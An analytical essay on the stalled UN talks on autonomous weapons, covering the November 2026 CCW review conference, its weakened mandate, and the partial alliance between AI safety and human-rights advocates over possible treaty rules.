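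The usefulness of autonomous weapons explains some governments' opposition to a ban better than any reason they gave in Geneva. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* links American resistance to Hegseth's demand for "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", and suggests that China is ahead in some areas. Governments also fear what the other side will do, which would hold back even a government that disliked the weapons. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements* describes their problem as how to restrain their own forces without giving a less conscientious enemy an advantage.

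This explanation is incomplete, because France, Germany and Italy also have large arms industries and worry about Russia, yet they called for negotiations. They may have expected a two-tier treaty to let them keep the weapons they need. Military value is a strong reason to refuse a total ban, but a weaker reason to refuse to discuss limits, particularly on weapons that target people.

### Difficulty of verification

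A country that gives up a weapon wants to know that its enemies have done the same. Satellites can count missile silos, but a piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft with different software, and an army could install the banned software an hour after inspectors left. In September, Turkey insisted that nothing in the report should require anyone to share source code or training data, which is much of what an inspector would ask to see.

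Verification is not a good explanation of the stall, although no treaty on these weapons is likely to solve that problem completely. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all spoke at the preparatory meeting, and none of them complained about verification. Governments have accepted treaties that nobody could check. The 1972 convention on biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret programme in breach of it. The protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors either, and seems to have worked because governments had little desire to cheat. Verification would probably become a serious obstacle if delegates began to draft rules that the major powers intended to keep.

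### Wars in progress

Current wars only partly explain why the talks stalled. Armies now use weapons with some autonomy in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and it is hard to get countries to give up a weapon in the middle of a war. But the 2021 review conference failed two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, with much the same countries objecting as now. Support for negotiations then grew fastest in 2025 and 2026, as reports of autonomous weapons on the battlefield multiplied. The wars seem to have made both supporters and opponents of negotiations more determined.

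Attention has also turned to decision-support systems. According to the Post, US forces used an Anthropic chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran. Bot Mutiny reports that on 28 February, American bombs hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 175 people. Palantir's Maven system had contributed to the targeting, and neither it nor the people who reviewed its data had flagged that the site was now a school. Humans approved the strikes in both cases, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered either.

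SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, thought governments might be missing a chance to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with wider discussions of military AI. The Minab strike is a fairly strong argument for connecting them. But a broader subject would give objectors much more to oppose, and the United States already votes against even studying it.

### Did the advocates contribute?

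The campaign's critics have long suspected that its name does harm. "Killer robots" suggests a machine with intentions, and one of the eleven principles of 2019 is that policymakers should not anthropomorphise the technology. India raised a related concern when it complained about stigmatising new technology, though it did not mention the phrase. Campaigners accepted that risk to get attention, and there is little evidence that the name lost them votes. Official documents use a duller term, and the campaign's name did not put off 163 governments. The science-fiction associations may have made it easier for Russia's ambassador to dismiss the subject in 2017, but Russia now talks about the weapons' advantages.

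The demand for a total ban probably did more damage, at least early on. Governments with automatic missile defences could not accept it, and those that disliked any regulation could cite it as proof that the campaign was unrealistic. Campaigners defended it by arguing that a simple rule carries more stigma. But the demand was probably not the main cause of the stall, because the review conference still failed in 2021, two years after campaigners adopted the two-tier approach. In October 2026 Postnikov was still rejecting a "total ban", although most governments on the other side were proposing prohibitions and restrictions.

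The advocates' responsibility for the choice of forum is harder to deny. They knew how the consensus rule worked, and several of them had been through two earlier campaigns that did not get what they wanted from the CCW. They stayed because the CCW is the one place where the major military powers discuss these weapons with everyone else. South Africa, which wants a treaty, made the same argument in September and warned against moving the talks elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told governments that the draft, the growing support and the end of the group's mandate made 2026 the moment to act within the CCW. By October the campaign was asking for negotiations with a one-year deadline. It advised governments to reject any mandate that aimed for less than a protocol, according to Løvold, who works for Lex International, a group that funds work on such treaties.

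### A treaty outside the CCW

In 1996, the CCW's parties tightened the rules on using anti-personnel landmines but did not agree to ban them. Canada then invited any country that wanted a ban to negotiate one separately. Those countries finished within a year, and 122 countries signed the treaty in December 1997. In November 2006, the CCW's parties could not agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, so Norway brought together countries that wanted one, and they adopted a treaty in May 2008. Both treaties could be adopted without unanimous agreement. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel joined neither.

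These treaties did affect some countries that had not joined them. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, partly because orders had dried up and the political climate had turned against them. But the treaties' effect was limited once a large war began. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, the United States sent Ukraine some of its own in 2023, and Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025.

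A separate treaty on autonomous weapons would be quite easy to start because many governments support one. It could prohibit anti-personnel weapons, set conditions for the rest, and stop banks and manufacturers in member countries from supporting the prohibited ones. It would probably do less good than the landmine treaty did. Most of the people maimed by mines lived in countries that could sign, clear their fields and destroy their stocks without American or Russian agreement, whereas an arms race in autonomous weapons is mainly between countries that would stay out. Singapore's objection is therefore stronger here than it would have been in 1997. Still, the only alternative to a treaty without the major powers may be no treaty, and diplomats can also use the threat of leaving the CCW talks as leverage. Belgium warned in October that failure would badly weaken confidence in the CCW's ability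 to deal with contemporary threats.

The majority tried the CCW once more. On 22 October the 50 states led by Ireland asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The next day Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the review conference's committee on the subject, circulated a slower plan, with 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol at the end. Both plans needed the consent of the United States and Russia, and the conference ended in November with an agreement to hold more talks, according to an Associated Press story in Arab News.

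## The November 2026 review conference

Governments had three plans to choose from when the conference opened on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had submitted the most ambitious one in October, as Løvold reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Their plan gave negotiators 25 days, over three sessions in 2027, to draft a protocol for that year's annual meeting. The seven states did not say which weapons the protocol should prohibit, but they wanted negotiators to build on the September report. That report bans almost nothing that wasn't already illegal, so the argument about drones that hunt people would have come later.

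Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer's plan was slower but not much weaker. It allowed 30 days over two years instead of 25 days in one, and it also ended in a draft protocol. According to *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Those talks could have lasted until 2031 and, even if they had gone perfectly, would have produced nothing binding on governments.

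### How large the majority was

By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The campaign had an interest in reporting a high number, but news reports gave similar figures, from "nearly 100" to "more than 100". If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they made up about three-quarters of its 128 members.

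The 163 votes in the General Assembly's First Committee three weeks earlier are a poor measure of support for a treaty. That resolution asked the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", as Løvold quotes it, and an instrument can be a voluntary code of conduct, so a government could consistently oppose binding rules without voting against the resolution. Countries outside the CCW could also vote on it. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey did not join the five countries that voted against it, yet two EU diplomats told Politico that all four resisted binding rules in Geneva.

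Far fewer governments insisted on speed. In October, 50 states had asked for a draft protocol by the end of 2027, but Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, counts only a dozen behind the one-year deadline at the conference. The dozen may be only the states that signed a formal paper, or most of the 50 may have already settled for Schialer's timetable, which a clear majority backed early in the week.

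Reports disagree about what France and Germany wanted. Both had joined the October call for a strict negotiating mandate, but the Guardian listed them among countries that did not want to be bound by a new law and preferred a nonbinding agreement, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). Politico's account, which Stanciuc summarises, is more specific and probably more accurate. It says France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and nonbinding parts, which would still have created some law, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Both countries seem to have supported a treaty when calling for negotiations, then sought a weaker agreement once they had to settle on a text with Russia and the United States.

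Britain's position is clearer. It had not joined the October call, and both newspapers put it among the countries resisting binding rules. British voters may disagree. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute that Løvold cites, 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control the use of AI weapons, though few people would tell a pollster that they oppose controlling such weapons.

According to the Guardian, China and Iran expressed support for a new protocol, or at least willingness to accept one. China's position went further than its cautious statements in the autumn, but China risked little by being agreeable while Russia was blocking everything. China also did not say what the protocol would prohibit, and its own 2018 definition of autonomous weapons would have covered almost no real weapon. American officials said that Presidents Xi and Trump had discussed human control of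 autonomous weapons that same week, but this did not make the United States any keener on a treaty.

### Russia's dispute over observers

Russia blocked the agenda at the opening session on Monday, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Russia objected to the speaking rights of observers, which may attend CCW meetings but cannot take part in decisions. Its main target was the European Union, an observer since 1995, which in recent years had often used those rights to condemn the war against Ukraine.

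*Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) describes Russia's conditions for observers. They would speak only in a single slot at the end of the day and in a "non-politicised manner". If any party complained that an observer had broken this rule, the whole slot would end. Ireland, which held the EU presidency, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany argued that it would let one delegation take over the powers of the conference president. The United States also objected, so the two main opponents of a treaty disagreed on this point.

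Russia had made the same demands the week before at two annual meetings, one on mines and booby traps and one on explosive remnants of war, and both ended without adopting an agenda. So it had not invented the quarrel to stop talks on autonomous weapons, but the dispute did help it use up time. Diplomats in the negotiations told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while the American delegates sought a text everyone could accept.

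Unlike many international bodies, the CCW could not settle the matter by majority vote, so delegates got around the Russian veto by meeting informally, without observers. This allowed the talks to go ahead but excluded the EU and the campaigners, which was more than Russia had originally asked for. On the last day, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair because the meetings had also excluded several countries that are not members of the convention.

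The drafting was private, so the fullest public account comes from Løvold, whose employer supports work towards a treaty. Some independent evidence supports that account. A draft that Reuters saw on Friday contains one of the phrases Løvold reports, and the Guardian and Politico describe the final wording as Løvold does.

### From "protocol" to "instrument"

Schialer's plan depended on the words "negotiate" and "protocol". Agreeing to negotiate would commit governments to bargaining over a legal text, and the resulting protocol would bind every country that accepted it. By Thursday evening both words were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark disputed wording. The proposed alternative to "negotiate" was "consider and formulate". Under that wording the group of experts would have carried on as before, since it had been formulating elements for years. The alternative to "protocol"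 was "instrument or instruments", which could mean voluntary guidelines, or guidelines now and a treaty later.

Delegates had also weakened the text's statement of purpose. The text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". Existing law does not ban weapons that select people as targets, so a protocol that only codified it would not ban them either. The change dropped most of what the Red Cross and the campaign wanted from a treaty, though a treaty was still possible.

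On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed negotiations on a "framework protocol". The protocol would specify and codify the law, help governments apply it, and "progressively develop further rules and other possible measures", wording that The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) quotes from the Reuters report. According to Løvold, nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was. A framework treaty normally states general duties and leaves the details to later agreements. The CCW is already a framework treaty, and its protocols are supposed to supply the details, so a framework protocol might have postponed any specific prohibition to another round of talks.

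There was a rumor among delegates that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. If that was true, no draft containing the word "negotiate" could have succeeded, but the majority kept making offers. The talks ran past their 6 p.m. deadline, and during the night the "framework protocol" became a plain "protocol", a slight improvement, and then "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol". This resembled the hybrid that France wanted, but a treaty was still the expected result, and anyone who wanted less would have had to argue for it. The next version removed the presumption and promised only "binding and non-binding elements".

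At about two in the morning, the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer included the word "binding", so there was no assurance that the result would be law. But it was better for the majority than Friday's draft in one respect, because it named both halves of the two-tier approach. Supporters of a treaty could have cited "prohibitions and restrictions" against any proposal for a text without prohibitions. Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate". By 3:30, the phrase had been removed and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

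The change of verb may matter less than it seemed from the headlines. In 2019 the General Assembly accepted a Russian proposal for a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later it adopted the convention. Diplomats can elaborate a treaty once they have agreed to write one. The Geneva text, however, no longer included an agreement to write a treaty, or any indication of what the document should prohibit.

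Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria had wanted a binding protocol within a year, but softened their positions in the final hours. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they were afraid of leaving with nothing. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, had said on Friday, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands." Admitting this left him little to bargain with, because everyone in the room knew that Russia could accept having no agreement.

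### What the mandate leaves open

The group of experts will now "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law and report back in 2028. Governments have not decided whether the instrument will be binding or what, if anything, it will prohibit. The group must report by the deadline whether or not its members agree. Even if it writes a protocol, a later CCW meeting would have to adopt it, and one government could block it there too.

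Still, the mandate is a small advance on the previous one, because the group now has to write an instrument and not only elements of one. It also has two years, as Schialer proposed, rather than the five the United States wanted. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. That seems right about their vetoes, which they kept, but the United States did not get its timetable or a promise that the result would only be guidelines. In Løvold's account of the last hours, all the refusals come from Russia. Nobody can tell whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock draft, because Russia objected and the United States never had to answer.

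### Four kinds of disappointment

Human-rights, humanitarian and AI safety organisations had made the same request before the conference. In September the Future of Life Institute co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former statesmen. Ministers and UN officials there asked for talks on a binding instrument to begin in November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). The result disappointed all of the advocates, but their complaints differed.

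Stop Killer Robots lamented a "watered-down mandate", according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay put civilians at risk because armies were already using the technology, "including AI in the targeting cycle". That phrase also covers decision-support systems, which the proposed treaty would mostly leave unregulated. Løvold reported that in October the campaign had called any mandate that left the result open "a meaningless waste of resources". The mandate that governments adopted largely leaves the result open, and the campaign's closest allies among them accepted it.

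Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, objected to the pace. She told the Guardian that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months, and dismissed the American plan for five years. The cluster munitions treaty took about 15 months from its first meeting in February 2007, but a willing group negotiated it outside the CCW, so it does not show how fast the CCW can work. The CCW's own protocol on explosive remnants of war would support her better. It took roughly a year once governments had agreed to negotiate it, a step they had not taken on autonomous weapons by November 2026.

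The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) was the mildest of the critics. During the conference, its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. The ICRC had asked for binding rules within a year, and after the conference it said it regretted the outcome. It did not condemn the governments that blocked a treaty, perhaps because it depends on them for access to prisoners and war zones.

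The Future of Life Institute was much angrier. Anna Hehir, who leads its work on military AI, accused a minority of states of "acting in the interests of tech bosses and arms profiteers". This might explain part of the American position, but it explains Russia's poorly, since Silicon Valley has little influence over Russia's delegation, which was the most obstructive. Max Tegmark blamed the consensus rule for an "empty agreement" and told the Guardian that "Slaughterbots are already here". If he meant drones that choose their own victims, Løvold provides some evidence by mentioning reports of civilian deaths linked to autonomous weapons in Ukraine, though nobody has yet used a swarm like the one in the film.

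News reports quoted Tegmark and Hehir speaking about atrocities, profits and years of delay, much as a human-rights campaigner might. Neither was quoted mentioning accidental war or AI escaping human control, the dangers that had brought many AI safety advocates to the subject.

### Those who call it progress, and those who want to leave

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the agreement a "significant achievement", but conceded that people might see the glass as half empty because Secretary-General Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. The Swiss foreign ministry's more positive statement, reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler 2026), welcomed "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" and a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the weapons' use. Both had reasons to judge the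 result favourably, since Nakamitsu's office supports the CCW and a Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, had presided over the conference. They can fairly point out that the task of writing a whole instrument is new. But the mandate's reported wording does not commit to regulation as firmly as the Swiss statement does, after Russia refused even the word "restrictions".

Others have given up on the CCW. Before the conference opened, Grete Herlofson, who heads the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a "parallel process" outside it, modelled on the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. By Friday several civil society groups wanted the same thing. Løvold wrote on Saturday that states serious about protecting people would "now have to pursue" legal rules on the weapons "elsewhere". Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, said the outcome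 called the viability of the present framework into question, though she did not quite argue for leaving the CCW.

A separate treaty would need a government to convene it, as Canada did for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions. The compromise in Geneva may have made it harder to find one. When Canada and Norway acted, they could say that the CCW had already refused what their allies wanted. This time the majority accepted a mandate that lasts until 2028, so any government reluctant to offend Washington can say it would rather wait for the group's report.

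## Where the two sets of aims coincide and where they part

The 2015 open letter let people sign the same demand for different reasons. Constitutional lawyers call this an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people settle on a concrete policy without agreeing on why it is right. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a standard example. In 1948, governments with very different religions and philosophies agreed that nobody may be tortured, though they had not first agreed on why torture is wrong.

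In 2021 two policy researchers, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, proposed that people worried about near-term AI problems and people worried about long-term ones should cooperate in this way. They thought it made sense when the deeper disagreement will not end soon and the practical problem is urgent. They argued mainly that cooperation would give both groups more influence, because officials are more likely to listen to experts who want the same thing and may treat a quarrelling field as a set of interest groups. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences agreed closely on concrete policies and built links with officials and with Soviet colleagues, which helped to bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. Nanotechnology researchers had a public feud in 2003 that left their field caricatured. These examples illustrate the argument more than they prove it, since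 the missile treaty also depended on two governments that were willing to make a deal.

Military AI is one of four areas where Stix and Maas thought such an agreement could work. It is the only one where they could point to years of collaboration, including by the Future of Life Institute. They did not discuss which rules the collaborators wanted.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, made a stronger claim, that each group has its own reasons to take the other's work seriously. Policies and collaborations formed now could affect what happens with much more advanced AI, and people who work on immediate problems could use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning. Aguirre's argument that a weapons treaty would be practice for governing general AI is an example of the first reason. A campaigner who thinks general AI is hype would reject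 that argument but could still support the treaty.

Stix and Maas admit that such agreements have weaknesses. They may be brittle, because nobody has worked out when the policy would stop suiting one of the parties. If somebody invented a cheap and reliable defence against drone swarms, the fear of mass killing would fade but the dignity argument would be as strong as before. They are also stopgaps, and settling early on one policy may cut short a discussion that would have led both groups to a better policy. Campaigners and researchers concentrated on weapons that fire without a human decision, while armies adopted software that proposes targets faster than people can check them. People may also agree only on a principle so vague that it commits nobody to anything. "Meaningful human control" comes close to this, as the different readings of the 2015 letter showed.

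### Six possible rules

How far the two sides agree depends on the rule. Judging by the reasons each side gives, six possible rules would get roughly this much support:

| Rule | Human-rights and AI ethics reasons | AI safety reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons that target people | Strong support: a machine should not decide to kill a person | Strong support: one person could no longer buy the means to kill thousands |
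| Ban on cheap, mass-produced swarms only | Weak support: bigger machines could still choose whom to kill | Strong support: it covers the likeliest weapon of mass destruction |
| Limits on machines that fight machines | Some support: bystanders may die, and wars may start more easily | Strong support: two automated forces could start a great-power war |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Some support: the main objection is to the bomb itself | Very strong support: the most lives are at stake |
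| Rules for software that proposes targets | Strong support: civilians are already dying in strikes that it helped to plan | Some support, strongest for software that warns of a missile attack |
| Ban on police use | Strong support: biased errors and repression do not require a war | Weak support: few deaths at a time, though dictators would benefit |

A ban on weapons that target people is the only one of these aims that both sides have good reason to make a high priority, and both have called for it. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023* (2024) describes the campaign's goal as a treaty against autonomous weapons that would target humans or would work without meaningful human control. Aguirre writes in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care* that the Future of Life Institute and other organisations have called for a ban on lethal anti-personnel weapons,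 though their motives vary and they are less united about weapons that fight other weapons.

The two sides would still care about different clauses. On the dignity argument, the wrong happens when a machine kills somebody, so a ban on *use* matters most. Mass killing depends on how many drones exist, so people who fear it need limits on manufacture and sale. A country could stockpile 200,000 hunting drones without breaking a ban on use, then kill a great many people with them at short notice. Since 2013 the campaign has demanded a ban on development, production and use, which would satisfy both sides, but negotiators often give up some clauses to reach agreement. In 1925 governments banned the use of chemical weapons but not their production or storage, and they did not agree on a treaty banning stockpiles until 1993.

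A ban only on swarms of small weapons, like the weight limit discussed in Boston in 2019, would give safety advocates most of what they want on mass destruction but do very little for the campaign. It might even set the campaign back, for the same reason Russell was uneasy about the idea.

The positions are nearly reversed for machines that fight machines. A missile battery that shoots down a missile doesn't violate anyone's dignity, and the campaign's objections mainly concern the people nearby. But Aguirre gives even a small rise in the risk of nuclear war more weight than almost anything else. Better engineering would not remove the problem. CNAS (2021) notes that Chinese and American scholars have both suggested that autonomous systems could speed up combat even when they work properly. Human-rights campaigners also warn about accidental wars and have no reason to oppose limits on such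 systems, but they would probably not spend years lobbying for a rule about air defences.

Human control of nuclear launch is the aim with the most lives at stake, and governments have already made some progress towards it. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi declared that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a similar position entered US law a few weeks later. Founders Pledge had earlier funded talks on AI between the two countries. In *Biden and Xi’s Statement on AI and Nuclear*, the Center for AI Policy, a US group that lobbied for AI safety laws, points out that the declaration is not binding, but expects a formal agreement on nuclear weapons to be far easier than one on other autonomous weapons. That seems right, since few leaders want to hand the launch decision to another person or a machine.

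The campaign's arguments have less force when applied to nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb kills soldiers and civilians alike whether an officer or a program launches it, so many disarmament campaigners would rather abolish the bomb than improve how leaders decide to use it. Some see the two aims as compatible. According to The Elders' *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), Nobel laureates who met at the Vatican in July adopted a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, and the signatories included the surgeon Denis Mukwege.

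Rules for software that proposes targets have moved up the campaign's agenda. In Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*, its director, Nicole van Rooijen, says the coalition has widened its work to include AI targeting systems, decision-support systems and the "automation of harm by armed actors" generally. She describes a "pipeline of harm" that begins when somebody collects personal data without informed consent and ends with an algorithm that picks out individuals to attack. AI ethics advocates have worked on the first half of that pipeline for years, so the campaign is moving closer to them, though not obviously closer to AI safety advocates. Founders Pledge is also concerned about decision-support systems, but it worries most about "strategic" risk, such as officers trusting a machine too readily in a crisis between nuclear powers. For example, a rule that made an officer spend ten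 minutes on each proposed strike against a house might save many families but do nothing about a false missile warning.

The two groups' aims differ most over a ban on police use. Stop Killer Robots wants to build norms against autonomous killing "in warfare, policing, border control and other circumstances", and people who worry about biased target profiles have as much reason to worry about a border post as a battlefield. A police robot would rarely kill more than a few people at a time, so it adds little to estimates of catastrophic risk. Safety advocates who fear that AI will help a small group seize permanent power have a better reason to care, because machines do not refuse orders. A protocol to the CCW would be a poor way to get this ban, since the convention is about armed conflict.

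Some organisations do not fit the table. Public Citizen's *AI Warfighting Is Dangerous, Lethal, Costly Without Protections* lists killer robots, automated nuclear launch and AI-processed intelligence together as dangers. WILPF, a women's peace organisation that has followed the Geneva talks for years, wants to prohibit all military use of AI. None of the six rules would satisfy it, and it might see a treaty that permits other military uses as a kind of endorsement of them.

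### What a treaty would leave undone

If a treaty banned autonomous weapons that target people and restricted other autonomous weapons, human-rights campaigners would turn to police forces and targeting software, and AI safety advocates to automated air defences, nuclear weapons and general AI. The two groups would presumably work together less. This need not harm the treaty. People who had worked on landmines moved on to cluster munitions in much the same way.

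A treaty outside the CCW, without the major military powers, could split the two groups earlier. People who think it wrong to let machines choose whom to kill would at least have the principle in law, but most of the danger would remain for people who fear swarms or an accidental war. Such a treaty would also set a discouraging precedent for regulating AGI, since the absent countries are the most likely to build it.

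Founders Pledge advised donors to concentrate on the likeliest users of the weapons, perhaps starting with talks between two of them. Human-rights campaigners take the opposite approach, modelled on the campaign to ban landmines. The Future of Life Institute has so far sided with the campaigners, and co-sponsored the New York forum before the review conference. AI safety advocates therefore disagree among themselves about the treaty at least as much as the institute disagrees with the campaign.

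Demanding a ban or nothing may hide some of these differences. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* (2026) argues that a "ban or bust" debate narrows people's idea of success, and that states may agree on more than they realise. The same may be true of advocates. A duty to test weapons before deployment, or a hotline for clashes between drones, would matter a lot to someone who fears accidental escalation but little to someone who objects to killing by machine, who might think it makes the practice look respectable.

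### Money, people and complaints

The clearest financial link is the 2015 grant of AI safety money to Heather Roff for her work with Article 36. Article 36's *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control* describes a plan to build a dataset showing how humans control existing and emerging semi-autonomous weapons, and to bring computer scientists, roboticists, lawyers and diplomats together to discuss meaningful human control. Article 36 would then take the results directly to diplomats (Future of Life Institute, 2023).

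It is less clear how much the two sides have shared since. In the last five months of 2025, after Stop Killer Robots began operating as an independent association, it took in about 1.2 million Swiss francs. Most of its money that year came through a Geneva foundation, and the accounts don't show whether any of it came from AI safety donors. The Future of Life Institute announced an advertising campaign of up to $8 million in early 2026 to get AI regulated in the United States. Autonomous weapons are now a small part of its work.

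The alliance seems to consist of individuals more than institutions. Peter Asaro, who took up the AI researchers' argument in 2015, is vice-chair of Stop Killer Robots. Beatrice Fihn, who became famous for campaigning against nuclear weapons, founded the treaty funder Lex International and has also signed a Future of Life Institute declaration against a race to superintelligence. Research on the wider divide suggests that this reliance on individuals is normal but fragile. Roytburg and Miller found that just 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between AI safety and AI ethics. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors from their network, the share of collaborations within a single field rose from 83% to 90%. It is unclear who would have kept the two sides in touch if Russell, Tegmark, Walsh and Asaro had all lost interest in 2016.

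Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish between "compartmentalized coexistence", in which two groups share a platform but pursue separate agendas, and "critical bridging", in which they work on a problem together and argue openly about their differences. They found 72 papers of the first sort and 59 of the second among more than 3,500. The weapons alliance looks more like coexistence. It presents governments with a united front, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recognise as an advantage, but the partners have seldom discussed in public which clauses they would give up. They have less excuse for this than most, because both fields complain about weak governance and poor coordination between countries. However, ethics researchers mostly want governance to establish who is accountable, while safety researchers mostly want it to make systems robust. In the weapons debate, the first group asks who is accountable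 when a weapon kills a family, and the second asks whether two swarms will start a war.

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) still treated the two groups as parts of one movement. Belfield, who worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, listed the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute alongside OpenAI and Russell's research centre as products of the same activism, and used autonomous weapons as his first example. Drawing on research about how experts influence policy, he argued that the AI community had done well because it had access to decision-makers, got involved early and was more united than its opponents. He thought the community might lose its advantage in unity, since people who wanted to work with armed forces could turn out to be more united. He also expected that, until somebody used the weapons, a lack of data on the harm they do would weaken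 the case for a ban. Both warnings now look fairly accurate, given what the leading AI companies have since agreed to.

Complaints about the alliance have come mostly from the safety side. Founders Pledge argues that the largest organisations concentrate on humanitarian problems, leaving strategic problems with little money or talent. Some effective altruists think autonomous weapons are unimportant. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) makes the opposite complaint, that AI researchers' attention to superintelligence may leave the immediate dangers of military AI inadequately addressed.

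AI ethics advocates have objected often and loudly to talk of superintelligence, but hardly at all to safety advocates' work on weapons. AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the effects of automated decisions, holds a typical position. Its *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) says that the group takes long-term risks seriously but rejects AGI as the sole focus, because existing models already need urgent governance. That position gives ethics advocates no reason to refuse help in opposing armed drones.

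### Later attempts at a joint front

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It compared AI with other technologies that society had paused because of "potentially catastrophic effects". Some of the best-known ethics researchers were hostile to the proposal, even though it would have slowed companies they had been criticising for years. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, whose signatories had written an influential paper on the dangers of large language models, replied that the harms of AI are "real and present" and result from what people and companies do with it. It called for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, objected in the institute's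 *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* that "hypothetical and long-term risks" distracted from the enforcement people needed at once.

A short statement in May 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI was received no better. Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had organised the statement, replied to such critics that AI poses many urgent risks besides extinction, according to TIME. Roytburg and Miller treat support for the pause as common to both fields, which is hard to reconcile with these reactions.

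Not all the critics opposed cooperation. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reports that Alondra Nelson, who had advised President Biden on science, signed a statement on AI harms along with DAIR's founder, Timnit Gebru. Nelson added that both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" needed urgent attention. She was a prominent figure on the ethics side who cared about future risks but still kept away from the institute's letter.

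That October the Future of Life Institute tried a different approach, writing to leading members of Congress with Encode Justice, a youth movement of nearly 900 members. Their letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), puts present harms first and rejects the "false choice" between today's harms and tomorrow's catastrophes. It asks for a federal licensing system in which developers would have to show that an advanced model was fair as well as safe before releasing it. Independent evaluators would test for discrimination, manipulation, loss of control and help with making weapons of mass destruction. The proposal was a serious attempt to serve both purposes with one rule, and it was more specific than anything in the pause letter.

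But eight days earlier, a much larger group had written to Congress separately. *Congress must regulate artificial intelligence to protect rights* (2023), from Human Rights Watch and 86 other human-rights and civil-rights organisations, urged lawmakers to concentrate on AI's current impacts, above all on marginalised communities. Both letters asked Congress to listen to civil society. Human Rights Watch and the institute had been on the same side over killer robots for eight years, but this had not led them to write together about anything else.

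The institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence returned to a single demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. It has more than 134,000 signatures, about four times as many as the pause letter. The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. They span an unusually wide political range, but that does not show unity between AI ethics and AI safety advocates. The statement has no demand about discrimination, surveillance or labour.

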